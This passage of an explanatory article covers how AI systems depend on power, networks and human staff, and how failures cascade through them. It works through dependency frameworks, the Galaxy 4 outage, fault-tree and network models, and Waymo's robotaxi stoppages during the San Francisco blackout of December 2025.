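# Infrastructure dependencies of AI systems and how failures cascade through them

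## What AI systems depend on and how one failure causes others

An AI system in use consists of a trained model and the chips, buildings, electricity, communication lines, other companies' software, and staff that keep it running and let people reach it. Each of these is a dependency, meaning a link through which the state of one system affects the state of another. Research on dependencies began before today's AI, with power grids, telephone networks, pipelines and railways, which governments call critical infrastructure. It developed after several failures around the turn of the century spread from one of these systems to others that looked unconnected. AI systems rely heavily on the same infrastructure, and other services, from customer support to taxis, now rely on AI systems.

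### A chatbot request and a robotaxi journey

When a person types a question into a chatbot on a phone, the phone looks up the company's address in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and sends the text over a mobile network or a home internet line. An identity service, often supplied by another company, checks that the person has logged in. The request then reaches a cloud region, a provider's group of data centres in one area, where ordinary servers check the user's payment plan, fetch the earlier conversation from a database and pass the whole text to the model. The model runs on specialised chips in a data centre that draws power from the grid and needs constant cooling. Smaller models may screen the question and the answer for dangerous content. If the question concerns recent events, the system may also call a search engine, which has its own data centres and staff. On-call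 engineers keep all these systems working, and they need logins, chat tools and network connections to do it.

The effect of a failure depends on which piece fails. If the search engine fails, the chatbot can still answer, but only with older information. If the identity service fails, people who have already logged in may be able to continue for a while, but nobody else can log in. Without the chips, or without power to them, the chatbot cannot answer at all. The company whose name is on the chatbot may own few of these pieces. A bank, for example, commonly rents its model from an AI developer, which rents computers from a cloud provider, which buys electricity from a utility.

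A robotaxi, or self-driving taxi, needs many of the same things as a chatbot, and some others. The passenger orders it through an app, which depends on the phone network, the identity service and a payment company. A dispatch server in a cloud region chooses a car and sends it the pick-up address over a mobile network. The driving software runs on a computer in the car, so the steering does not have to wait for a distant data centre. It combines sensor readings with a stored map. The car can also request advice from remote human staff, a service called remote assistance. People at a depot charge, clean and repair the car. It also depends on the streets, the traffic lights and the police, which the operator does not control.

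A robotaxi carries its own battery and can keep driving after a power cut, but it still depends on the grid indirectly, through the traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company designed its robotaxis to treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may occasionally request confirmation that its choice is safe. The car therefore also depends on the people who answer those requests. In the terms of Lewis and Petit's *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, the car's link to the lights is a first-order dependency, because it is direct, and its link to the grid through the lights is a second-order one.

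### The 2001 framework

Most of the vocabulary for such links goes back to *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001). Lewis and Petit report that American homeland security still uses the paper's classification more than any other. *Critical Infrastructure Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies* (Petit and Lewis, 2015) reproduces the two basic definitions. A dependency is a connection through which one infrastructure's condition affects, or relies on, the condition of another. An interdependency is a dependency that runs in both directions.

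Writers often confuse "dependency" with "interdependency", which means mutual dependency. *Interdependency*, an entry in the online infrastructure protection glossary CIPedia, criticises this confusion and adds that mutual dependency "seldom occurs". A small chatbot company depends on the grid, but its disappearance would not noticeably affect the grid. A cluster of very large data centres and the grid depend on each other, because grid operators have to balance supply against demand at every moment and a sudden drop in the cluster's demand disturbs the grid.

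Rinaldi and colleagues sort the links into four classes, which can overlap. The older examples below come from passages of their work that Penn State World Campus reprints for a course on health-care infrastructure.

- Physical: one system needs the material output of another, as a coal-fired power station needs the railway that brings its coal. A data centre has a physical dependency on the grid that supplies its electricity.
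- Cyber: the state of a system depends on information that arrives through an information network, as a railway depends on the computers that manage its wagons. A robotaxi has a cyber dependency on the server that transmits its next pick-up address.
- Geographic: one local event can change the state of several systems because they are close together, as with a power line and a fibre-optic cable slung under the same bridge. Two data centres whose cables share a trench can both lose their connections to one careless excavator.
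- Logical: the link is none of the other three and usually runs through human decisions, as when cheap petrol sends holidaymakers on to the motorways. When one chatbot goes down, its users may move to a rival and overload the rival's servers.

The geographic class fits this scheme poorly. Rinaldi and colleagues point out that traffic on the bridge does not affect the cable beneath it, and a fault in the cable does not affect the traffic. By their own definition, neither depends on the other, and they are only exposed to the same accident. Lewis and Petit keep the class but concede that it does not describe a functional connection. It is useful mainly as a reminder to check which systems are physically close together.

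The logical class has the opposite problem, because it is too broad. Reilly, Baroud and colleagues (2021) call it a catch-all and divide it into several parts in *Sources of uncertainty in interdependent infrastructure and their implications*. Petit and Lewis find in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses* that analysts rarely include logical links in their assessments. That is a serious gap for AI systems, because wiring diagrams don't show human decisions such as how many people are on shift to help the cars or which rival the stranded users turn to.

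### How failures combine

Rinaldi and colleagues also distinguish three ways in which failures can be related, and Stergiopoulos, Kotzanikolaou and colleagues (2016) use the same definitions in *Time-based critical infrastructure dependency analysis for large-scale and cross-sectoral failures*. In a cascading failure, a disruption in one system makes part or all of another unavailable, as when a data centre loses power and the chatbots running there stop. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail at the same time for a shared reason, such as a flood that reaches two data centres on the same river. In an escalating failure, a disruption in one system worsens or prolongs a separate disruption in another. Suppose a software bug halts a fleet of robotaxis during an unrelated mobile outage. Staff cannot reach the cars over the network and have to drive to each one, so a problem that would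 have lasted an hour lasts all day.

The remedies also differ. A second supplier protects well against a cascade, but not against a flood that reaches both suppliers. Escalation is harder to prepare for, because each operator's plan tends to assume that everything else is working.

How far and how fast a failure spreads depends on coupling, which Rinaldi and colleagues treat as another dimension of interdependence. Two systems are tightly coupled when a change in one reaches the other almost at once, and loosely coupled when stocks, spare capacity or the ability to wait absorb the change. A power station with weeks of coal in its yard is loosely coupled to the railway that supplies it. A live chatbot is tightly coupled to the chips that compute its replies, but an overnight job that summarises a company's documents on the same chips is loosely coupled to them because it can usually wait until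 the next day.

Little (2002), in *Controlling Cascading Failure*, draws on Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, which argues that large accidents are to be expected in complex, tightly coupled systems. We can predict that these systems will fail, but not how. According to Little, whether the effects die out or grow depends on how tightly the systems are coupled, how strong the effects are, and whether there are countermeasures such as spare capacity. Recorded cascades have spread less far than Perrow's thesis might suggest. Stergiopoulos and colleagues cite failure statistics from media reports in which cascades were more frequent than expected but rarely affected anything four or five links from the origin. Media reports probably miss weak effects at the far end of a chain, so the true depth may be somewhat greater.

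### Galaxy 4

Rinaldi and colleagues' first example is the failure of Galaxy 4, an American communications satellite, on 19 May 1998. Shortly after 6 p.m. Eastern time, it lost the ability to keep itself pointed at Earth and began to spin. Its owner, PanAmSat, declared it unrecoverable the next day. Paging companies had used the satellite to relay messages to their ground transmitters, which broadcast them to pagers, the small receivers that doctors and police officers used at the time to get urgent calls.

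About 40 million pager customers lost service, an estimated 90 percent of all American subscribers, according to RCR Wireless' *Sky Falls on Pager Service*, a trade-press report from the following week. CBS News' *Glitch Zaps Pagers* (1998) put the share at 80 to 90 percent and reported that the outage also affected public radio stations and card readers at petrol pumps. Other effects listed by Little include disruption to cash machines and card authorisations, and hospitals that could not page their doctors.

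The failure cascaded from the satellite through the paging companies to the hospitals, and every link was a cyber dependency. Among the paging companies it was also a common-cause failure, because the ten largest carriers all relied on the same satellite. How an event is classified depends on which systems the analyst compares. For a hospital already dealing with an emergency that evening, it would also have been an escalating failure, because the hospital could not call in extra staff.

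The satellite had two onboard processors that could keep it pointed, one of them a spare, but both failed (Carlowicz, 2002, *Storms from the Sun*). PanAmSat attributed one failure to crystals growing in the circuits and the other to an unexplained random event, which would make the two faults unrelated. Space scientists blamed a series of solar storms that had filled the region with high-energy electrons in the preceding weeks. Nobody could retrieve the satellite to find out which explanation was right. If the scientists were right, the processors were never fully independent, because a spare in the same orbit is exposed to the same radiation.

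Loose coupling sped up one carrier's recovery from the Galaxy 4 satellite failure. PanAmSat moved its customers to other satellites fairly quickly, and redirecting the signal up to them was fairly simple, but technicians had to reconfigure the dishes on the ground by hand, transmitter by transmitter. RCR Wireless counted 20,500 transmitters across five carriers, and some customers waited days. One carrier, SkyTel, had paid for a second satellite and for transmitters that could receive from either one. An investment analyst remembered that "we all laughed at" the company for this expense in 1995. SkyTel's one-way network tried Galaxy 4, waited 72 seconds for a response and then switched, and the service was back in ten minutes.

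### What makes a dependency hidden

A dependency is hidden when the operator has not recorded it, or when it matters only under conditions the operator has not tested. Such dependencies are seldom kept secret. The paging carriers knew which satellite they used, but a hospital that bought pagers had little reason to know, and no reason to know that a competing carrier used the same satellite.

One reason is that an organisation may be several steps removed from the infrastructure it depends on. Stergiopoulos and colleagues observe that owners usually assess risk at the level of their own organisation and may not know or care about threats from the infrastructures they rely on. The bank with a rented chatbot has a contract with the AI developer but probably none with the cloud provider. It may never learn which company supplies the cloud provider's login system, though a failure there could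 also stop the chatbot.

Backups can also share a dependency that nobody has noticed. A hospital that had bought pagers from two of the big carriers as a precaution would very likely have lost both in the 1998 outage. A case closer to a modern data centre occurred in Rome in 2004. According to Stergiopoulos and colleagues, a pipe supplying the cooling plant of a major telecommunications site broke and flooded the building. The water cut the main power supply, prevented the emergency generators from starting and damaged the batteries. These three power sources would look separate on a diagram, but water from one pipe could reach them all. Fiumicino airport had to close check-in and baggage services, banks and post offices slowed down, and the city's electricity distributor lost remote monitoring and control of its network. Similarly, a company might keep a second chatbot supplier in reserve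 without knowing that both suppliers run in the same cloud region or on the same underlying model.

Some dependencies arise only in an emergency, as Reilly and colleagues point out. A hospital does not need diesel lorries on a normal day, but once the power lines are down and its generator has run for a while, it needs fuel, a driver and a road clear of fallen trees. So does a data centre on backup power. Reilly and colleagues also object that most models treat dependencies as fixed and binary, when real ones vary in strength. A robotaxi operator, for example, may list its remote staff as a dependency and have plenty of them for an ordinary Saturday, but not know how many it would need if half the traffic lights in a city went dark at once.

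### Into AI systems, out of them, and round again

A failure passes into an AI system when something it relies on breaks, such as in a blackout, a cut cable or a cloud outage. Operators plan for these failures first because they lose the service themselves. A failure passes out of an AI system when the system stops or produces wrong results and other people's activities suffer. If a company's support chatbot goes down, customers phone a call centre that may have cut staff because the chatbot was handling most of the questions. If a robotaxi stops in a traffic lane, it holds up everyone behind it, including people who have never used one. Those people have no contract with the operator and no say in its backup plans, so outward failures get less attention than they deserve.

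In the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, failures spread in both directions within hours. Dark traffic lights caused a spike in confirmation requests from Waymo's cars, and according to Waymo, the resulting delays added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that cars froze mid-ride across the city. Such failures can form a loop if jammed streets slow the repair crews, which keeps the lights dark and the requests coming. Neither account describes this last step in San Francisco, but it is plausible.

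Researchers disagree about how often failures spread back to their source. Little predicted that some failures would return and worsen the original outage. During the 2001 California power crisis, power cuts reduced natural-gas production, which left less fuel for gas-fired power stations. However, studies of incidents reported in the press found hardly any mutual dependency between whole infrastructures, only between components within them. This finding is a reason not to assume that everything depends on everything else, but it is weaker evidence about AI systems because AI tools are increasingly used to repair failures.

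An engineering team might use an AI assistant to diagnose faults in the same cloud region that the assistant runs in. If the region fails, the assistant fails too, so the engineers work more slowly and both stay down for longer. The dependency is easy to miss because different departments probably record what the team uses the assistant for and where it runs. The team can easily break the loop by keeping a second tool in another region and practising without either tool, but only if someone has noticed the dependency beforehand.

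## Calculating how far a failure spreads

Engineers, economists and physicists have built methods for estimating how far a failure travels along such links. A fault tree gives the probability of losing a service. The inoperability input-output model gives how much each sector loses. Interdependent-network models show whether damage stays partial or brings down everything. Logical rules trace a failure from one named component to the next.

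### Fault trees and shared causes

A fault tree starts from the event an operator wants to avoid, such as "the robot fleet has no mobile connection", and works backwards to the faults that could produce it. The branches join at OR and AND junctions. At an OR junction any one fault is enough, and the probabilities roughly add if they are small. At an AND junction all the faults have to be present at once, and the probabilities multiply if the faults are independent. The analyst has to supply the list of faults, a probability for each, and the junctions.

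Suppose a fleet's cars can use two mobile carriers, and each carrier is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. The fleet loses its connection only when both are down:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the time

That is 53 minutes a year. The multiplication is valid only if an outage at one carrier makes an outage at the other no more likely, and that is doubtful for carriers that share masts, a fibre route or an electricity supplier. A common correction splits each carrier's outages into a part of its own and a shared part that takes down both. If a tenth of the outages are shared, both carriers go down together 0.1% of the time for that reason alone, and each has separate outages for the other 0.9%:

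0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108, or about 0.11% of the time

The fleet now loses its connection for about nine and a half hours a year, eleven times as long as before, and shared causes account for more than 90% of that. Adding a third carrier exposed to the same causes would only reduce downtime to 0.10% of the year. Keeping two carriers and halving the shared fraction would reduce it to about 0.06%.

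The answer therefore depends mostly on the shared fraction, which is also the hardest input to find. A year of logs shows how often each carrier fails, but joint failures are rare, and their causes are in other companies' records. The value of one tenth used here is only an illustration. For power grids, *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review of the physics literature, lists the tendency of a group of components to fail together among the good predictors of a cascade's final size.

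Fault trees have two other weaknesses. Their branches run one way, so they cannot show a telecoms outage worsening the power cut that caused it. In an ordinary fault tree, each item is also either fully working or fully failed.

### The inoperability input-output model

The inoperability model allows both loops and partial losses. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) credits it to Haimes and Jiang, who in 2001 adapted the economist Wassily Leontief's method of describing an economy by what each industry buys from the others. Each infrastructure gets an inoperability, a number from 0 (normal service) to 1 (complete loss), and the model is one line:

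q = Aq + c

In the equation q = Aq + c, c is the list of direct losses, q is the list of final losses, and A is a table of coefficients. Each coefficient gives the share of one infrastructure's loss that passes to another. The final losses appear on both sides because they feed back into each other.

Take a storm that directly removes 30% of the power supply. Power depends 0.1 on telecoms, which grid operators need for control. Telecoms depends 0.5 on power. A robot fleet depends 0.2 on power, for charging, and 0.6 on telecoms. That gives three equations:

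- power = 0.3 + 0.1 × telecoms
- telecoms = 0.5 × power
- fleet = 0.2 × power + 0.6 × telecoms

Substituting the second equation into the first gives power = 0.3 + 0.05 × power, so the power loss is 0.3 ÷ 0.95, or about 32%. Telecoms loses half of that, about 16%. The fleet also loses about 16%, with about 6% coming directly through power and 9% through telecoms (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

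*Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) presents the model as a sequence of rounds, which makes the cascade easier to see. Power loses 30%, telecoms then loses 15%, and that loss takes another 1.5 percentage points off power. Each time round the loop, the added loss is a twentieth of the previous one, so the total settles. If the coefficients were large enough for the loop to amplify the disturbance, the losses would keep growing and the formula would have no meaningful answer.

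Three-fifths of the fleet's loss comes through telecoms. An operator who checked only the fleet's own electricity supply would have expected a loss of 6%. If the telecoms company installed enough batteries to halve its dependence on power, the fleet's loss would fall to about 11% without any change at the fleet.

The coefficients are the difficult part. Analysts can take them from experts' judgement or from statistics on trade between industries, but trade statistics have their own problems. Dietzenbacher and Miller argued in 2015 that the inoperability model is just Leontief's model with each loss divided by normal output. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) reproduces the algebra and confirms it. Leontief's equation traces a fall in demand from customers back to suppliers. When people buy fewer cars, for example, steelworks sell less steel.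 A blackout spreads the other way, from supplier to customer. Spending is also a poor measure of dependence. The fleet's phone bill may be a tiny part of its costs, but the cars get no new trips without a connection.

The model is linear even with perfect coefficients, so doubling the storm doubles every loss. Many services instead have a threshold. Suppose the help desk that advises the robots can answer 100 requests an hour. If requests rise from 40 to 80 an hour, it can still answer them all. At 120 an hour, the desk leaves 20 unanswered every hour, and the wait keeps growing for as long as the surge lasts. No single coefficient fits both cases, and one estimated from ordinary months would be close to zero, so the forecast would fail in the conditions it was meant for. Economists have nonlinear alternatives, such as computable general equilibrium models, which also allow for customers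 switching to substitutes, but these need much more data.

### Interdependent networks and sudden collapse

The main result of *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) is a threshold. According to *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), the paper was inspired by the 2003 Italian blackout, in which failures in the grid and in communication networks worsened each other.

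The model has two networks, A and B, with equal numbers of nodes. Think of A as power stations and B as the computers that control them. Links join the nodes of each network at random, and every node in A also depends on exactly one partner in B, and the reverse. A node keeps working on two conditions. Its partner must work, and it must belong to its own network's giant component, the one connected cluster that contains a sizeable share of all the nodes. The cascade then runs as follows:

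1. A random fraction of the nodes in A fails, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. Network A breaks into pieces. Every node outside the largest piece fails, and so does its partner in B.
3. Network B, which has different links, breaks up in its turn and passes failures back to A.
4. The exchange continues until neither network loses any more nodes.

What survives is the mutual giant component. The inputs are k, the average number of links per node, and p, the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage. When k is the same in both networks, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to one for P, the mutual component's share of all nodes:

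P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

The term e^(−kP) is the probability that none of a node's links leads to the surviving core, so the bracket is the probability that at least one does. A node needs such a link in both networks, so the bracket is squared. For a single network, the formula is the same without the square.

The square changes how the end comes. A single random network shrinks smoothly and loses its giant component when p falls to 1/k. Two coupled networks collapse at p = 2.4554/k, and just before that point the mutual component still contains 1.2564/k of the nodes. With four links per node, the single network keeps a core until 75% of its nodes have gone. The pair collapses once about 39% have gone, and the core drops from 31% of the nodes to nothing. Solving the two formulas for k = 4 shows how little warning there is:

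| Nodes removed at the start | Core of a single network | Mutual core of two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

Hubs, which are nodes with very many links, make a single network more robust to random failure. In the coupled model they make the system less robust, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner that fails early. Valdez and colleagues found that near the threshold, the core shrinks very slowly for many steps before it collapses, which could leave time to stop the cascade with few resources.

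Later versions of the model relax the strict pairing. Some control equipment can run on batteries for a while without the grid, and if enough nodes are independent in this way, the collapse becomes gradual again. Geography can undo that benefit. Valdez and colleagues report that when each network is a flat grid with links only between neighbours, and a node may depend on a distant node in the other network, any share of dependent nodes, however small, makes the collapse abrupt. In some spatial versions, a local hole above a critical size spreads until it destroys the whole system, whatever the system's size. This matters for substations and phone masts because one storm can disable several in the same area.

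### Logical rules for named components

To determine whether losing a particular substation will disable a particular mast, which random networks cannot show, an analyst can write a rule for each component. *On the Entity Hardening Problem in Multi-layered Interdependent Networks* (2014) gives the example b1 ← a1a3 + a2, which means that the communication device b1 works if the power components a1 and a3 both work, or if a2 does. To run the model, the analyst marks some components as failed, then applies every rule repeatedly until nothing changes.

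Roy, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A New Model to Analyze Power and Communication System Intra-and-Inter Dependencies*, added partial failure and named the result the Modified Implicative Interdependency Model, or MIIM. A component's state is 0 (failed), 1 (reduced) or 2 (fully working). At each step, its new state follows from its rule and the current states of the components it needs:

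new state of i = Fᵢ(current states)

The rules use three operators. Min-AND returns the lowest of its inputs and applies when a component needs all of them. Max-OR returns the highest and applies when a component works with any one of them. New_XOR returns the common value if all inputs agree and 1 if they differ, which suits a component that draws on several sources and can keep working at a reduced level without some of them.

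A rule for a robot fleet might be fleet = server min-AND (carrier A max-OR carrier B). If the server is at 2, carrier A at 0 and carrier B at 1, the max-OR gives 1, the higher of the two carrier levels. The min-AND then gives 1, the lower of that result and the server's level, so the fleet runs at a reduced level.

Roy and colleagues tested the model on a standard benchmark grid with 14 buses, the points where power lines meet. They simulated an attack that destroyed one substation. Its data cables failed at the next step. Two devices that collect data from several substations then dropped to reduced operation, and the cascade stopped. Under the older two-state rules, those two devices failed outright, and the control centre lost readings from two or four other buses, depending on the cabling. On a larger benchmark, the three-state predictions gave an operator a more accurate picture of the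 grid. This is weaker support for the model than it seems, because a model that predicts fewer lost sensors will generally produce a better picture, whether or not those sensors would survive a real attack.

Two simulations from 2026 combine MIIM with American outage records for 2015 to 2023. In *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks*, Graham, Webster and colleagues (2026) built four scenarios and used the number of customers in the records to set the initial damage, from 15% to 35% of the substations in a 118-bus benchmark. The worst scenario, an extreme coastal storm, initially disabled 158 of 446 components, and the cascade raised the number affected to 179. An inland disaster initially disabled 68, and the number affected grew to 93. Across the four scenarios, the cascade added between 18 and 25 components and settled within three steps,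 so most of the loss came from the initial damage. Graham and colleagues warn that the three-step result is specific to this benchmark and that their conversion from customers to substations is a scaling rule without a physical basis.

*Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (Ganbold, Webster and Roy, 2026) examines regions that suffer severe outages year after year. Each simulation run disabled or degraded up to ten power buses. In the high-impact scenarios, communication components failed at about 2.5 times the rate of power buses. Ganbold and colleagues then ranked components by how much protecting each one would reduce the damage, and compared this with a ranking based only on position in the network. Twelve components were in the top fifteen of both rankings, though only two held the same rank. Part of this overlap arose because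 the simulation was more likely to strike buses in central positions.

Sohini Roy, the first author of the original MIIM paper, is also an author of both 2026 studies, and neither study checks the model against a real blackout. A rule model is also only as accurate as its rules, which leave out hidden dependencies. Rules of this kind don't calculate overloads either. Valdez and colleagues call the lack of real data on connected networks a significant problem for the field. *6G Resilience*, a 2025 white paper on future mobile networks by Alves, Mahmood and colleagues, lists identifying dependencies as an open research gap.

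### The dispute over topological models

A topological model considers only which nodes are connected to which. Its critics mainly object that when a power line fails, its current shifts to all the parallel routes at once rather than spreading from neighbour to neighbour. The next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared connectivity loss with the size of simulated blackouts. Connectivity loss is a measure of how many generators the remaining nodes can still reach after a failure. They removed nodes, either at random or deliberately, from models of 40 areas of the eastern American grid, and simulated the resulting power flows and overloads. Averaged over many runs, the two measures showed similar trends. For individual runs the correlation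 was 0.477, and for random failures it was 0.210. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts.

The choice of model also affects which sites look worth protecting. Wang and Rong argued from a topological model that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate damage, and the claim reached government and the press. In simulations by Hines and colleagues, removing ten lightly loaded nodes blacked out 5% of demand on average. Removing ten random nodes blacked out 20%, and removing the ten busiest blacked out 72%.

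Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, turned the same criticism on coupled networks. They took a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and added a communication network that let a control centre read the lines and cut demand before overloads spread. They then varied the share of grid nodes connected to it, under three assumptions:

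- In the "Vulnerable" version, a failed communication node shuts down the generators and customers at its grid node, and power failures disable communications in return.
- In the "Ideal" version, communications have perfect batteries and never lose power.
- In the "Intermediate" version, a communication node fails with a probability equal to the share of demand lost at its grid node.

With 5% of nodes failing at random, more coupling made the grid less robust in the Vulnerable version and more robust in the other two. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, run on the same networks, no coupling was always best, because this topological model includes the harm a connection can do but not the control it makes possible. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), which uses another type of model, reports that an intermediate number of links between networks is best, because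 some links absorb excess load but too many let cascades spread in from neighbouring networks. Korkali and colleagues found no such intermediate optimum, and they caution that a real grid would differ from all their simulations.

Valdez and colleagues, two of whom (including Buldyrev) helped create the original model, defend it but concede that it "cannot be directly applied" to a grid and its control system, which the 2010 paper mentioned only as an illustration. A grid does not need a giant component, and operators sometimes split a grid into islands on purpose to stop a cascade. Valdez and colleagues reply that physicists build simple models to find out which mechanisms are possible, and that an engineering model with hundreds of parameters makes those mechanisms hard to see. They add that control-system failures often play a crucial part in real blackouts.

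The two sides now agree on the central point. Valdez and colleagues write that coupling helps if a failed control node leaves its power station running, and hurts if it shuts the station down. The same distinction applies to robots connected to a central server. The connection is mostly a benefit if a robot that loses it can finish its trip alone, but if robots stop when they lose it, every network fault disrupts the fleet.

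Valdez and colleagues describe communication failures that accelerated the collapse of the grid in the Italian blackout, whereas Korkali and colleagues cite reports that these failures slowed the restoration of power, making the blackout longer but not wider. If that is right, Italy is an example of an escalating failure more than a cascading one. *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks* (2020) supports this reading more generally. It reports limited evidence that failures spread instantly between real networks, but ample evidence that a damaged network takes longer to repair when the networks that support the repair crews are down. After Hurricane Sandy, investigators recorded at least 85 such cases. The inoperability, network and rule models, in the forms given here, stop once the damage stops spreading, so none of them calculates how long the repair will take.

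## Remote human operators and the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

During the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the street, although they had their own batteries and, as far as anyone has shown, a working connection. Waymo says its remote staff could not answer all the cars' requests in time. A rule such as "the fleet works if its server and one mobile carrier work" omits the staff who answer those requests.

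### How a robotaxi asks for help

Waymo set out the procedure in a letter of February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published together with replies from six other companies. A request goes through these steps:

1. The driving software meets a situation it finds ambiguous and sends a question, sometimes even when it could confidently go ahead alone.
2. A dispatch system passes the question to a free agent who holds the certificate for that type of question.
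3. The agent looks at the scene and sends back a fact or a suggestion, such as a path around an obstacle.
4. The car compares the suggestion with what its own sensors show, and follows or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next question, usually from a different car.

According to Waymo, the car itself resolves the vast majority of the questions it sends to remote agents before a reply arrives, and the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds". The signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds each way to the American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines, so nearly all of the delay comes from an agent reading and deciding, or from the car waiting for an agent to become free.

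Waymo's remote agents cannot steer, brake or accelerate its cars. A specially trained agent can prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to creep on to the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 nobody had used this tool outside training. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. To move a stopped car out of a junction, a Waymo agent can only suggest a path, and if the car doesn't take it, someone has to go to the car.

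People in the field disagree about how much remote operators contribute. Waymo's position is that they advise the car and do not control it (*Advice, not control*, 2026). Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of self-driving cars, rejects this in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026). He argues that every robotaxi has remote drivers and that what matters is whether the car and its assistant are acceptably safe together. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that none of the seven companies would tell the senator how often staff intervene. It also cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that, despite its ability to reject bad advice, illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave it wrong information.

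At a dark traffic light, a Waymo car may ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross, and it then waits until someone answers. Waymo (2026) explained this in a January 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the ride service. The agent's answer is therefore closer to a requirement than to advice. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, thinks such waiting should affect how engineers classify the system. A "level 4" vehicle can reach a safe state, called a minimal risk condition, without a human. Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably only level 3, the class that relies on a person as backup.

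### Seventy people on duty

Waymo had about 70 agents "on duty worldwide at any given time" in February 2026 for a fleet of about 3,000 cars in six cities, or about one agent for every 43 cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the company "employs" 70, which is almost certainly an error. Waymo's letter and blog post both use the phrase "on duty", and keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 working hours a week, or nearly 300 people working 40 hours each.

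The 70 agents include the Event Response Team, the senior agents in the United States who deal with collisions, police and tow trucks. All 70 serve every city at once, and each may answer only the kinds of question they are certified to handle. The number available to answer a San Francisco car about a dark traffic light was therefore probably well below 70. Waymo's filing gives no staffing figure for the day of the blackout.

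Waymo plans its remote operator staffing from past requests for help, sorted by city and time of day. This works when the requests are unrelated, as when one car meets a double-parked lorry and another a closed lane, because the total across thousands of cars is then fairly steady. In a blackout the requests have a common cause. The cars all tend to request help in the same situations, and each one meets junctions with dead traffic lights repeatedly on a single trip.

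### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune. The times below come from Waymo's filing and the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also wrote on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments.

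| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:18 p.m. | Firefighters leave for the burning substation and arrive two minutes later |
| About 3 p.m. | With power out at its own facilities, Waymo starts calling some cars back; city dispatchers start ringing its emergency hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests climb far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way |
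| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters leave for a separate fire off Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports to the city about robotaxis reach their peak |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and Waymo describes the first hours as free of notable problems. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, told city supervisors at a March 2026 hearing that trouble with the robotaxis began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Fire department records support at least part of her account. A Waymo was already blocking traffic at the substation when the first crew arrived at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests.

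### How many cars stopped

Waymo at first refused to say how many of its robotaxis had stalled. At a conference with the regulator on 9 January, its representative cited trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported. Three weeks later, the company disclosed that 829 of its vehicles had spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that the fleet had logged 1,593 "stoppage events" there. The regulator defines such an event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

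Waymo's robotaxis made 1,593 stops, involving at most 829 cars. That is an average of nearly two stops per car, so some cars got going and stopped again. Several accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED wrote of more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, of over 1,500 stalled ones, but Waymo had only about 1,000 in the whole city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The number of stops also overstates the effect of the dark signals, because it includes stops for ordinary reasons such as a congested merge.

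Counts of the cars that people had to retrieve differ by only one or two. Waymo reported that the car drove on by itself in over 96% of the stops, which leaves at most 63 retrievals. A spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and emergency crews made two more. SFCTA counts at least 63 in all, and SFMTA assumed as many as 64. The more important disagreement is over how often emergency crews had to move a car themselves. Waymo knew of two cases, while the city has records of at least four and suspects there were more.

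### The queue

A queue depends on how many requests arrive each hour, how long each one occupies an agent, and how many agents there are. The staff can answer

60 × agents ÷ minutes per request

in an hour. Once more than that arrive, a backlog builds up, as in the earlier help-desk example.

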